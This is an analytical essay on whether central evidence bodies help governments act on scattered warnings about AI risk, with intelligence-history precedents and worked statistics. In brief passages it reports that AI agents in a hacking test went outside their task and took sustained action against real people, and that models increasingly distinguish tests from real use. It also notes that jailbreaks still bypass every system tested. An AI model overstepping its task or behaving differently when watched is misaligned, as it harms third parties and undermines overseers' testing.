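# Central evidence bodies and scattered warnings about AI risk

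## Scattered warnings and the bodies meant to gather them

A central evidence body is an organisation set up to gather evidence from many sources and give decision-makers one assessment. The United States created one for foreign intelligence in 1947, and governments created another for climate science in 1988. Since 2023 several have appeared for artificial intelligence (AI), where evidence of danger comes in pieces from the companies that build the systems, outside testers, universities, government laboratories and accounts of accidents. Supporters of such bodies usually cite a past disaster in which several offices each held part of the warning and nobody combined the parts in time.

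### What reached a government in late 2026

A British minister who wanted to know, in the last days of November 2026, how worried to be about the newest AI models could start with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In August, Anthropic published a risk report with some passages blacked out and shared a private version with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

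On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on what METR learned inside the company about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, so outside readers at least know that material is missing. Seeing the redacted material would not settle everything, since the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen it were quite unsure how to interpret much of it.

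Two weeks later, the same organisation published a different sort of document, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) worked only with public models and reported that abilities useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

The minister's own government also had a laboratory, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute compared the hacking skills of "open" models, whose files anyone can download, with those of the best closed ones. Its researchers estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute published its work on how AI models persuade people in an academic journal, *Science*.

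In August the AI Security Institute also disclosed an accident of its own, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) used their internet access during a hacking test to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff counted the episode as one of several across the sector. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published the next day.

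These documents have little in common beyond their subject. A company chooses what to print in its risk report. METR writes for the public but negotiates its access, a journal article is written for scientists, and an incident notice reaches people who follow the institute's blog. Some of the writers do cooperate. METR has piloted risk assessments with five large companies, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But each writer is responsible for only one document, and the minister has to work out whether the documents agree and what they add up to. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, published in late 2024 on the website of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, described the international arrangements as a patchwork, and two years later there were more such arrangements.

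### Pearl Harbor and the missing centre

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 people. The surprise was puzzling, because American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for years. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the explanation that still frames the subject. It distinguishes signals, which are reports that point to the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material that arrives with them. Washington had plenty of signals, but they were scattered among several government agencies. Some were lost among reports that pointed towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them. Nobody at the centre had put them all together. Wohlstetter, quoted in Zarate and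 Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), blamed the failure on "a plethora of irrelevant" material, not on a lack of relevant material.

One such signal came in January 1941, when the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a tip from the Peruvian minister there that Japan would, if trouble came, attempt a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* attributes the neglect of this tip partly to the lack of agents in Japan who could check it, and partly to the lack of an independent agency to collect and interpret such reports. The decoded messages did reach senior officials, but Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* cites with approval the judgement that nobody took responsibility for them because everybody shared it. Wohlstetter cautioned that signals which look unmistakable today were ambiguous in December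 1941, when there was good evidence for every wrong reading of them.

The case also shows why analysts distinguish strategic warning, that a kind of danger is growing, from tactical warning of what will happen, where and when. Washington had strategic warning, since it could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and troop deployments, but it did not foresee the attack on Hawaii that Sunday morning. Most of the warning the British minister had in November 2026 was also strategic. A finding that abilities useful for AI research are rising fast is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show which model will cause which harm.

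If pieces of a warning sit in different offices, the natural remedy is one office that receives them all. Congress and President Truman created the CIA in 1947, by the agency's own account while "looking back to the lessons of Pearl Harbor". Wohlstetter's book came fifteen years later and provided a theory for a remedy that already existed. The commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cited her work to draw parallels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. In 2004 Congress put a new Director of National Intelligence above the agencies.

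A central office addresses some of the problems Wohlstetter diagnosed better than others. It deals directly with dispersal, but it overcomes secrecy only if those who hold the secrets share them. Truman had already learned this from the smaller Central Intelligence Group he set up in 1946. Its director had no power over budgets or staff, and the military services "jealously guarded" their information. An AI body that can read METR's conclusions but not the evidence Anthropic redacted is in a similar position. A central office also still receives all the noise, only in one place. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book locates the danger in "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar threats, which centralising information will not cure by itself.

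### Synthesis, fusion and testing

People who call for a central body on AI may have any of three jobs in mind, each needing different staff, legal powers and sources.

Evidence synthesis means combining published findings into one assessment without collecting new data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works this way, and so does the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on over 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They said they aimed to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Synthesis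 is valuable because anyone can look up its sources, but it works less well in AI because companies keep so much unpublished. The climate panel relies mostly on public and academic research. In AI, according to the article on the OECD's site, industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 compared with academia's 15, and holds much of the data on their effects.

Intelligence services use the word "fusion" for giving the same analysts reports from several agencies, including secret reports. Its clearest product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal American assessment of a question such as another country's weapons programme. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which works for the US Congress, describes analysts drawing on human spies, intercepted communications, overhead surveillance and foreign media. An analyst writes a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then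 negotiate over it, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* calls potentially "quite lengthy". The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes agency representatives going through the full text line by line and attaching a level of confidence to each key judgement. This process requires a right to see other people's secrets. METR's work at Anthropic resembled fusion on a small scale, with one company and on terms the company had accepted.

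First-hand testing produces new evidence, while a literature review can only collect existing findings. Testers give a model tasks and record what it does; when outsiders do this before the public release, it is called pre-deployment testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in its first two years, in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology. The time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system tested could still be bypassed somehow. However, Bengio and colleagues report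 that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability.

The confusion matters because the two favourite precedents involve different jobs. People who ask for "an IPCC for AI" want synthesis, while those who invoke Pearl Harbor want fusion, since the evidence that was not brought together in 1941 included secret intercepts that no survey of published work would have contained. A synthesis body can do its job and still miss an unpublished result inside a company, so a government that expects it to warn of such results has chosen the wrong kind of body.

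In practice, these categories overlap somewhat. The CIA both collects and evaluates secrets. The UK institute tests models, and it also ran the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with the Canadian research centre Mila.

### The bodies compared

Seven organisations supply most of the evidence on whether gathering warnings helps. Two are American intelligence institutions. According to the CIA, the 1947 act charged the agency with coordinating the nation's intelligence and made its director the president's main adviser on intelligence. The 2004 act gave that advisory role to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees 18 agencies. The newest body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly established on 26 August 2025 with 40 members. The American testing institute, originally the US AI Safety Institute, is now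 called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Body | Founded | Inputs | Output | Who approves the text | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1947 | Secret and open sources, its own and other agencies' | Intelligence assessments; until the 2004 reform, its director also issued the National Intelligence Estimates | The CIA's director | The president; since the reform, also the Director of National Intelligence |
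| Director of National Intelligence | 2004 (by law) | Reports of the 18 agencies | National Intelligence Estimates and daily briefings | For estimates, the Director together with the agency heads, who may record dissent | The president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 1988 | Mainly published research | Assessment reports every several years, with summaries for policymakers | Scientists write; member governments approve the summaries line by line | Member governments and the UN climate talks |
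| *International AI Safety Report* | 2023 (mandate); first full edition 2025 | Published research | Periodic report without policy recommendations | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility | Governments and the public |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | Published research | Yearly summary report without policy prescriptions | The panel's members | UN member states |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Its own tests, some with company access | Test results, trends report, incident notices, letters | The institute, inside the science department | Ministers; much of its work is public |
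| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 (renamed 2025) | Its own tests, under agreements with companies | Test results and technical guidance | The center, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency | The Secretary of Commerce |

The column on approval doesn't show some of the largest differences. Governments can argue over each sentence of a climate summary before it is published. Governments that nominate experts to the *International AI Safety Report* don't have that power. Their nominees comment on drafts, and the writing team decides what to do with the comments. For American intelligence estimates, the law provides for dissent, a recorded disagreement by a participant in a joint assessment, and an agency that loses the argument can put its own view in a footnote.

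People disagree about whether governments would hear warnings about AI sooner, and act on them better, if a single organisation gathered the evidence and told them what it adds up to. Some say yes, because each piece of evidence looks weak alone, but decision-makers can hardly ignore the assembled evidence. Others say a central body makes matters worse, because each review and negotiation can delay or soften a warning. A third group says that evidence was never the main obstacle, and that leaders who do not want to act will find a reason not to in any report.

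## The case for gathering the evidence in one place

People who want a central evidence body for AI argue mostly from history. Two American inquiries, one into Pearl Harbor and one into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found warnings spread among officials who had not shared them. Both recommended making somebody responsible for bringing all the information together.

### The two inquiries

The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) published its report to the US Congress in July 1946. A month later the Central Intelligence Group, the small forerunner of the CIA, copied out the main findings on intelligence in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). Much of the trouble was between two commanders on the same island, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short of the Army's forces in Hawaii. Kimmel learned four times between 3 and 6 December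 1941 that Japanese diplomatic posts were destroying their codes, which nearly every witness took as the clearest sign that week that war was close. He did not tell Short. Short testified that the news would have affected him "more than any other matter", though there was some evidence that he had heard it from his own staff.

Each commander also assumed the other was keeping watch. Short thought the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel thought the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. After the raid, Army radar operators plotted the Japanese planes flying back to the north, where a search might have found the carriers. Kimmel said he did not receive the plot for two days.

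Secrecy did similar damage in Washington. The FBI's job was to catch spies, but nobody told it that in February 1941 Tokyo had sent its Washington embassy an outline of what Japanese spies should find out. Officers kept no record of who had read which decoded message. The committee recommended completely integrating Army and Navy intelligence to avoid "the pitfalls of divided responsibility".

The committee's endorsement was qualified. It only partly believed witnesses who blamed the system, because no amount of coordination could make up for a "lack of alertness and imagination". It was also unsure what Kimmel and Short would have done if they had seen every intercept.

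The 9/11 Commission made a bolder argument in *How to Do It?*, a chapter of its 2004 report. It wrote that phrases such as "connecting the dots" describe "the symptoms, not the disease". The underlying problem, it argued, was that nobody was in charge of a case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in government, assign tasks and check that people did them. It wrote of the intelligence agencies that "no one component holds all the relevant information". In January 2000 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The information was available only if somebody outside the agency asked for it, and nobody did.

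The commissioners blamed a culture of "need to know", which assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

The commissioners' remedy was "unity of effort". They wanted a new National Counterterrorism Center that would both pool intelligence on terrorism and plan the response. An existing centre had pooled the intelligence since 2003, but its staff had no authority over operations. If the National Security Agency learned that a suspect was flying to Bangkok, for example, the new centre would work out who the person was, assign tasks to the CIA, the FBI and the border authorities, and be responsible for following the case. Another reason for a single centre was that the country had too few experienced analysts and linguists to staff the several separate units already analysing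 terrorism.

The commissioners admitted that such a centre might "concentrate too much power in one place". They also wanted agencies to search one another's databases directly, so that information would not have to pass through a hub.

### The proposal of October 2023

Philip Zelikow, who directed the Commission's staff, later wrote in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) that many of the arguments about reorganising intelligence came down to one question: "Who will decide what channels to watch?" In 2023 he put his name to a proposal that raised the same question about AI.

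On 19 October 2023, in the weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), they wrote that before governments regulated AI they had to deal with "lawmakers' basic lack of understanding" of what it is and how fast it is developing. The new body would only synthesise evidence, and would give governments a "long-term monitoring and early-warning function".

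Eight days later five more people signed a fuller version: Zelikow, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published it. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a panel that would at first be "a purely fact-finding exercise". The panel would report regularly on what AI could do, what the risks were and when to expect particular milestones. Where no agreed measure of progress existed, it would help to create one. It would leave AI issues other than safety and security to different bodies and avoid acquiring any power to regulate.

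The two plans Zelikow worked on therefore take opposite views of the centre's powers. The 9/11 Commission wanted its centre to direct planning because pooled reports alone had not produced joint action. The 2023 group wanted its panel to stay out of policy so that governments and companies would trust it. The difference makes some sense, since an American president can order American agencies to share information, while nobody can give that order to AI companies in several countries. But it leaves the panel dependent on goodwill. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that companies would be expected to report to a trusted body, and said it would still collect everything public where it could not get full access. Two of the seven signatories ran AI companies at the time, which could suggest either that companies would cooperate or that they preferred a body without powers.

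Others wanted more than periodic reports. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, in *The world needs a global AI observatory*, proposed a standard database of AI incidents, a register of the most important systems, and protection and incentives for whistleblowers. They argued that "the greatest risk now is multiple unconnected efforts". In a longer account of the plan, Mulgan and Siddarth added that an observatory would have to work far faster than the climate panel.

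### The evidence dilemma

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support an international report, but they did not create the panel that Suleyman's group had asked for. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, became the report's chair. He wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was "inspired by" the IPCC, the international climate panel.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) justified gathering the evidence in one place by citing the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI can change faster than scientists can study it. If AI's abilities suddenly leap, a government that has waited for proof of a risk may be too late to reduce it.

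For example, work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report appeared in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which had passed an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. There was no public information on how o3 handled open-ended practical work. A minister deciding whether the results were a warning had little more than test scores to go on.

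Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, describes the same choice. A government that acts on thin evidence has set a low threshold for alarm, so it catches more true dangers but raises more false alarms than one that waits. Moving the threshold only trades missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both at once, the government needs better evidence, and this is the best argument for a body that collects it.

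### Common facts, authority and expertise

Supporters also expect a common text to stop governments quarrelling over facts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a summit in New Delhi that the UN's scientific panel on AI would provide a "shared baseline of analysis". Without one, he said, "fragmentation wins" and regions end up with incompatible policies and technical standards (UN News, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, 2026). He told the panel's first meeting that it would help decision-makers move from "competing claims to shared facts" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

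At least one government body has used such a baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) builds directly on Bengio's report for its account of what AI can do, and quotes the passage on the evidence dilemma in full. It also treats that report's record of expert disagreement as valuable. Bengio's contributors had said openly that they still differed on several questions, "minor and major". So a baseline can settle what models have done so far, but it is much less likely to settle what they will do next, which is what governments mostly argue about.

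A central body might also carry more weight with ministers than its sources do separately. A minister can ignore one laboratory's blog post more easily than an assessment that the minister's own government helped to set up and nominated experts for. When the UN panel's preliminary report went to every government on 1 July 2026, Guterres called the panel "an authoritative reference point" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio said that evidence had begun to appear for risks that had been "only theoretical" and that the next move was up to policymakers. Both men were talking about blame as much as persuasion, since a government that has received the assessment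 cannot later plead ignorance.

Governments without AI experts have the most to gain from a single assessment. Britain has an institute that runs its own tests, but few countries have anything like it. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United Nations reported that when Guterres announced them, he said the panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity". Mila reports that the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described their first report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that develop no AI. The 9/11 Commission's worry about scarce experts applies even more strongly between countries than within one, and with a single assessment, small states don't each have to hire their own team.

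The preliminary report does not cover military uses of AI, however, and the panel judged the evidence on the wider economy and the environment too uneven for firm conclusions. It is therefore less useful to a small state worried about jobs or a neighbour's drones.

### How much pooling can add

Supporters also claim that many weak signals add up to a strong one. This is the only claimed benefit that can be checked with arithmetic.

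Suppose an AI model is either harmless or dangerous, and a tester examines it and reports a score. By chance, some harmless models score high and some dangerous ones score low. The usual measure of a report's quality is its detectability, d′. This is the difference between the average scores of dangerous and harmless models, counted in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A report with d′ = 0.5 is weak because the two groups' scores overlap by about four-fifths.

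If the tester then accepts a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless average. The average dangerous model scores only 0.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, so a dangerous model sets off the alarm only if chance raises its score by at least another 1.145. In a normal distribution that happens about 13% of the time, so the tester misses about seven in eight dangerous models.

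If nine testers examine the same model independently and a central office averages their scores, much of the luck cancels out. The distance between the two groups stays the same, but the standard deviation of the average falls to a third of what it was for one tester. In general, *n* equally informative and independent reports raise detectability from d′ to d′√*n*, which here means from 0.5 to 1.5. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the office catches about 44% of dangerous models.

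Nine separate offices cannot get this result by each sounding its own alarm. If they set their thresholds high enough to keep their combined false alarm rate at 5%, at least one office will catch a dangerous model only about 17% of the time. A minister also has good reason to take an alarm from the central office more seriously than one from a single tester. If one model in twenty is dangerous, the central office's alarm is right about 32% of the time and the single tester's about 12%.

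The calculation treats every report as a measurement of the same thing, but reports can also contain different facts that are more useful together. In Hawaii, the Army had a radar plot showing which way the planes had gone, and the Navy needed it to send ships to look for the carriers. In AI, a tester may know that a model can write working malicious code, while a company knows that a particular customer has been asking for some. Combining these two facts may be far more useful than averaging reports, provided that the same people receive both.

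### When the reports share a source

The figure of 44% depends on the nine testers making unrelated mistakes. If they use the same flawed test or rely on the same company's briefing, some of their errors are identical, and averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone has made. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, worked out the loss for equally good experts. If the correlation between any two reports is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* reports are worth only

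*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine reports with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 2.6. Detectability rises to only 0.81 and hits to about 20%, so most of the gain from pooling has gone.

| Correlation between reports | Nine reports are worth | Hits with nine reports | Hits with unlimited reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 44% | close to 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 30% | 47% |
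| 0.3 | 2.6 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 14% | 15% |

The last column shows why shared sources are the main limit on pooling. Any number of reports with correlation ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. A central office with nine reports would do better to bring the correlation down to 0.1 than to collect a thousand more of the same kind. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". The percentages are only illustrations, because real reports differ in quality and rarely come as neat scores. The upper bound, however, does not depend on the choice of nine reports or a 5% false alarm rate.

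An office that overlooks the correlation will also be overconfident. In one of Kahn's examples, two forecasters put the chance of an event at 70% and 80%. If their information is independent, the forecasts reinforce each other and the combined figure should be 88%. If their information is almost entirely shared, the combined figure should fall between the two, at 76%. An office that mistook shared information for independent information would report 88% when it should report 76%.

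In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) found the same fault on a larger scale with AI agents, using more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The model wrote reports on invented documents, and a program combined them as if they were independent. With one report, the program's range for the right answer contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, the range was so narrow that it contained the right answer only 26% of the time. The fault disappeared when the reports drew on enough separate sources. The model's errors in repeated readings of the same evidence correlated at about 0.72, which should concern any office that plans to use many copies of one model as its analysts.

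Bara also proved that nobody can tell in general from the reports alone whether they are independent, because one source or several can produce exactly the same set of reports. Software that looked for duplicates didn't help, because its estimate of the number of sources changed a lot when the wording changed and hardly at all when the true number of sources changed fourfold. An office therefore has to ask where each report came from, and the people who wrote it have to be willing to say.

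This matters a great deal for AI, where so much of the evidence starts inside a few companies. Of the documents the British minister could read in November 2026, Anthropic's risk report and METR's two papers about Anthropic all drew on material Anthropic had supplied. METR's staff added their own judgement and saw things the public could not, so the three documents together are stronger evidence than one independent report but weaker than three. The AI Security Institute's tests of open models add more, because anyone can download those models, so nobody has to rely on a company's account of them.

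A central body can itself make experts' opinions more correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) pointed out that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and that the group's combined judgement can get worse. A body that circulates a draft before asking a hundred experts for their opinions will get fewer than a hundred independent ones. It can easily avoid some of this by asking the experts to write down their estimates before they see the draft.

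## The case that a central body weakens or delays warnings

A central body that circulates one draft among its experts can make their errors more alike. Critics think it can also weaken or delay warnings as they pass from experts to ministers. Three critics developed this argument most fully: Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics; the economist Luis Garicano; and Paul Pillar, who had been the US national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia. All three thought the 9/11 Commission had misjudged what central control could do.

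Posner's book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* appeared soon after Congress adopted many of the 9/11 Commission's proposals. According to the Hoover Institution's summary (2005), Posner argues that the Commission exaggerated the benefits of centralising control and neglected the research on surprise attacks and on organisations. In *Intelligence Failures*, Garicano and Posner (2005) then used organisational economics, the study of how the arrangement of people and decisions affects results, to examine the 9/11 inquiry and a later one into Iraq's supposed weapons. They criticised the new post of Director of National Intelligence, but much of their reasoning applies to any body that stands between the people who notice a danger and the people who can act on it.

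### The extra layer

The Director's staff had grown to about 1,000 people by 2006. Posner called it "a new bureaucracy layered on top of the intelligence community", a remark that Tanji, a former intelligence officer, quoted with dismay in the blog post *True this*.

Posner's *The Reorganized US Intelligence System after One Year* (2006) explains the objection to adding a layer above the intelligence agencies, in a passage that the security site OODA Loop reprinted. Reports going up arrive late, and some arrive distorted or not at all. Orders coming down are also late and misunderstood. The agencies compete for their new boss's favour, and those that have lost their direct line to the president become demoralised. The people at the top can't be expert in everything the agencies do.

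Some of this loss happens even when everyone is honest and competent. *Decentral Intelligence Agency* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that people at the top of a hierarchy demand shorter reports because the full record would overwhelm them. A tester's hundred pages on an AI model might become two pages for the head of the laboratory, a paragraph in a joint assessment and half a sentence in a minister's briefing. Each cut is reasonable, but the odd detail that worried the tester is the easiest to drop because it takes the most explaining.

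A central body can also delay warnings. Sah (1991) noted in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that coordination almost always causes delay, since each decision has to wait for people to make other decisions and pass them on. The delay probably does more harm when circumstances change quickly. This is a serious problem for AI because a developer may have replaced a model by the time a panel agrees on a statement about it.

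Pillar, who had worked inside the agencies, doubted that their formal structure had much effect on whether officers helped one another. In *Unintelligent Design*, written for The National Interest when the Director's office was five years old, he attributed cooperation mostly to informal contact among people working on the same problem. The best-known lapses before 9/11 involved officers who were slow to put names on watch lists. Pillar thought they had the procedures they needed but used them carelessly or were overwhelmed by irrelevant information. He also gave an example of the Director's office displacing people who knew more. It removed CIA representatives from some interagency committees so that it could take the intelligence seat itself, although the CIA was still heavily involved in the subject.

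The 2004 reform may not be a fair test of centralising. Moskowitz (2006), in *Uncertain Shield*, a review of another of Posner's books in the CIA's journal, replied that intelligence had become less centralised, because the Defense Department was playing a larger part and the old post of Director of Central Intelligence, whose holder had both run the CIA and led the other agencies, had been split in two without any gain in power. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, an opinion article from 2004, had warned that a director who did not run the CIA might be weaker than the old one. Pillar agreed that splitting the job was a "deconsolidation", and thought that anyone who wanted a single overseer should have strengthened the existing one. So the American case is better evidence about adding a weak layer than about having a strong centre. Posner was also writing only a year after the change,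 and called his forecast that it would "amount to rather little" a guess.

### Herding on one view

Herding means following the opinion around you instead of your own evidence. Garicano and Posner linked it to the way the intelligence agencies are organised, and Posner's books describe the incentives behind it. Analysts who go along with a mistaken consensus share the blame, while one who dissents and turns out to be wrong takes it alone. Even a dissenter who is right about the danger will often be wrong about the date, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore. Most people in that position will keep quiet, particularly if the person they would contradict also decides their promotion.

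Posner thought the Commission's members had also conformed to one another's views. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) quotes his complaint about its "misguided quest for unanimity". Pillar noted that people who tell agencies to work together more closely often also tell them to avoid groupthink, and that the Commission had never weighed one demand against the other. An Israeli inquiry drew the opposite lesson from the surprise of the 1973 war and blamed too little decentralisation, according to Director Blue (2005), a blog that relayed Posner's argument.

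More sharing would not have prevented some intelligence failures, because the evidence was already public. In *Better Intelligence Reform*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote that analysts ignored public evidence about India's nuclear tests because they did not believe India could conceal a test. A central body helps prevent that sort of mistake only if someone in it starts from a different assumption.

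Critics also worry that a single assessor gives politicians one person to pressure. Brookings raised this against the Commission's plan to put the new director inside the White House. Congress put the office elsewhere, but the criticism has continued. The Washington Times (2020) carried an opinion article blaming centralisation for a surge in groupthink and cautious analysis. Radio Free's *The Office of Director of National Intelligence Should Not Exist* (2026) argues that central control of analysis gave the White House and the Pentagon more influence and made politicised intelligence more likely. Both are opinion pieces, so they are better evidence that the objection persists than that it is correct.

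An estimate can protect minority opinions by recording dissent, but a dissenting footnote depends on an agency having its own analysts and reasons for disagreeing. If the central body absorbs those analysts, fewer people are in a position to dissent, even though the right to do so remains.

### Reorganising instead of repairing

Pillar believed that the public wanted catharsis after the attacks and that the Commission supplied it. The Commission published its proposals in the middle of the 2004 presidential campaign. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, almost immediately endorsed all of them, and President Bush felt obliged to follow. Few people asked whether a new director would have made any difference to the plot.

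The idea was also much older than the attacks. Zelikow, who had directed the Commission's staff, traced it to a March 1971 report by James Schlesinger, an official in President Nixon's budget office. Pillar concluded from this history that the Commission had picked up a ready-made remedy, while Zelikow concluded that the agencies had needed stronger common management for decades. The dates fit both readings and don't settle whether the proposal was good, but they do mean that the plot cannot have inspired it.

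Reorganising appeals to politicians because people can see it happen. *Intelligence Redo Is Harshly Judged* (Pincus, 2006), a Washington Post report of Posner's speech to CIA lawyers, quotes him as saying that the overhaul had done nothing to fix the flaws that the attacks exposed. Posner had argued that most intelligence failures are not failures of organisation. Moskowitz agreed, but found that Posner had touched on only a few of the other problems.

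Pillar also pointed to the disruption that reform causes. Officers have to find new contacts, and people who have never worked together have to learn how. A reform therefore has to bring a large benefit just to make up for the disruption. He did not want to abolish the Director's office, because another reorganization would have been just as disruptive, and he credited the office with helping the agencies' computer systems work together.

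### Review in series and in parallel

We can work out whether an extra reviewer helps or harms, at least in a simple case. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled organisations that choose between good and bad projects. They assumed that every reviewer makes mistakes and tells the others only "yes" or "no". For this report, the projects are warnings, and accepting one means sending it to the top.

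Suppose each of two reviewers passes a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. If they work in series, so that both must pass a warning before it goes up, a true warning gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they work in parallel, so that either can send it up, a true warning gets through with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a false one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

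Series review therefore loses more than a third of the true warnings, which is what critics object to, but parallel review lets through half of the false ones. To choose between them, we need to know how common true warnings are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The two designs treat a warning differently only when the reviewers disagree, in which case parallel review sends the warning up and series review stops it. The chance that the reviewers disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for a true warning and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a false one.

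Now take 10,000 warnings, of which one in 100 is true. That makes 100 true warnings and 9,900 false ones. The reviewers will split on 32 of the true warnings and on 4,158 of the false ones. By sending these up, parallel review catches 32 more dangers at the price of 4,158 more false alarms. It is the better design only if

32 × (cost of a missed danger) > 4,158 × (cost of a false alarm),

so a missed danger must cost more than about 130 times as much as a false alarm.

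Whether parallel review is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate, the share of warnings that are true. If one warning in ten is true, parallel review is worthwhile once a missed danger costs about 12 times as much as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 is true, a missed danger must cost about 1,300 times as much. Suppose that investigating a false alarm costs a government £1 million and one warning in 100 is true. Parallel review is then worthwhile for dangers that would cost more than £130 million. The danger that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, while the danger of a chatbot giving poor tax advice to a few thousand people probably does not. Neither design is better in general, so a government could sensibly use a different one for each kind of danger.

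Critics of central bodies tend to picture timid reviewers. If each reviewer passes only half of the true warnings and a tenth of the false ones, two in series pass a quarter of the true warnings, and the break-even ratio falls from 130 to about 36. The case for adding another layer is therefore weaker when each layer already filters more.

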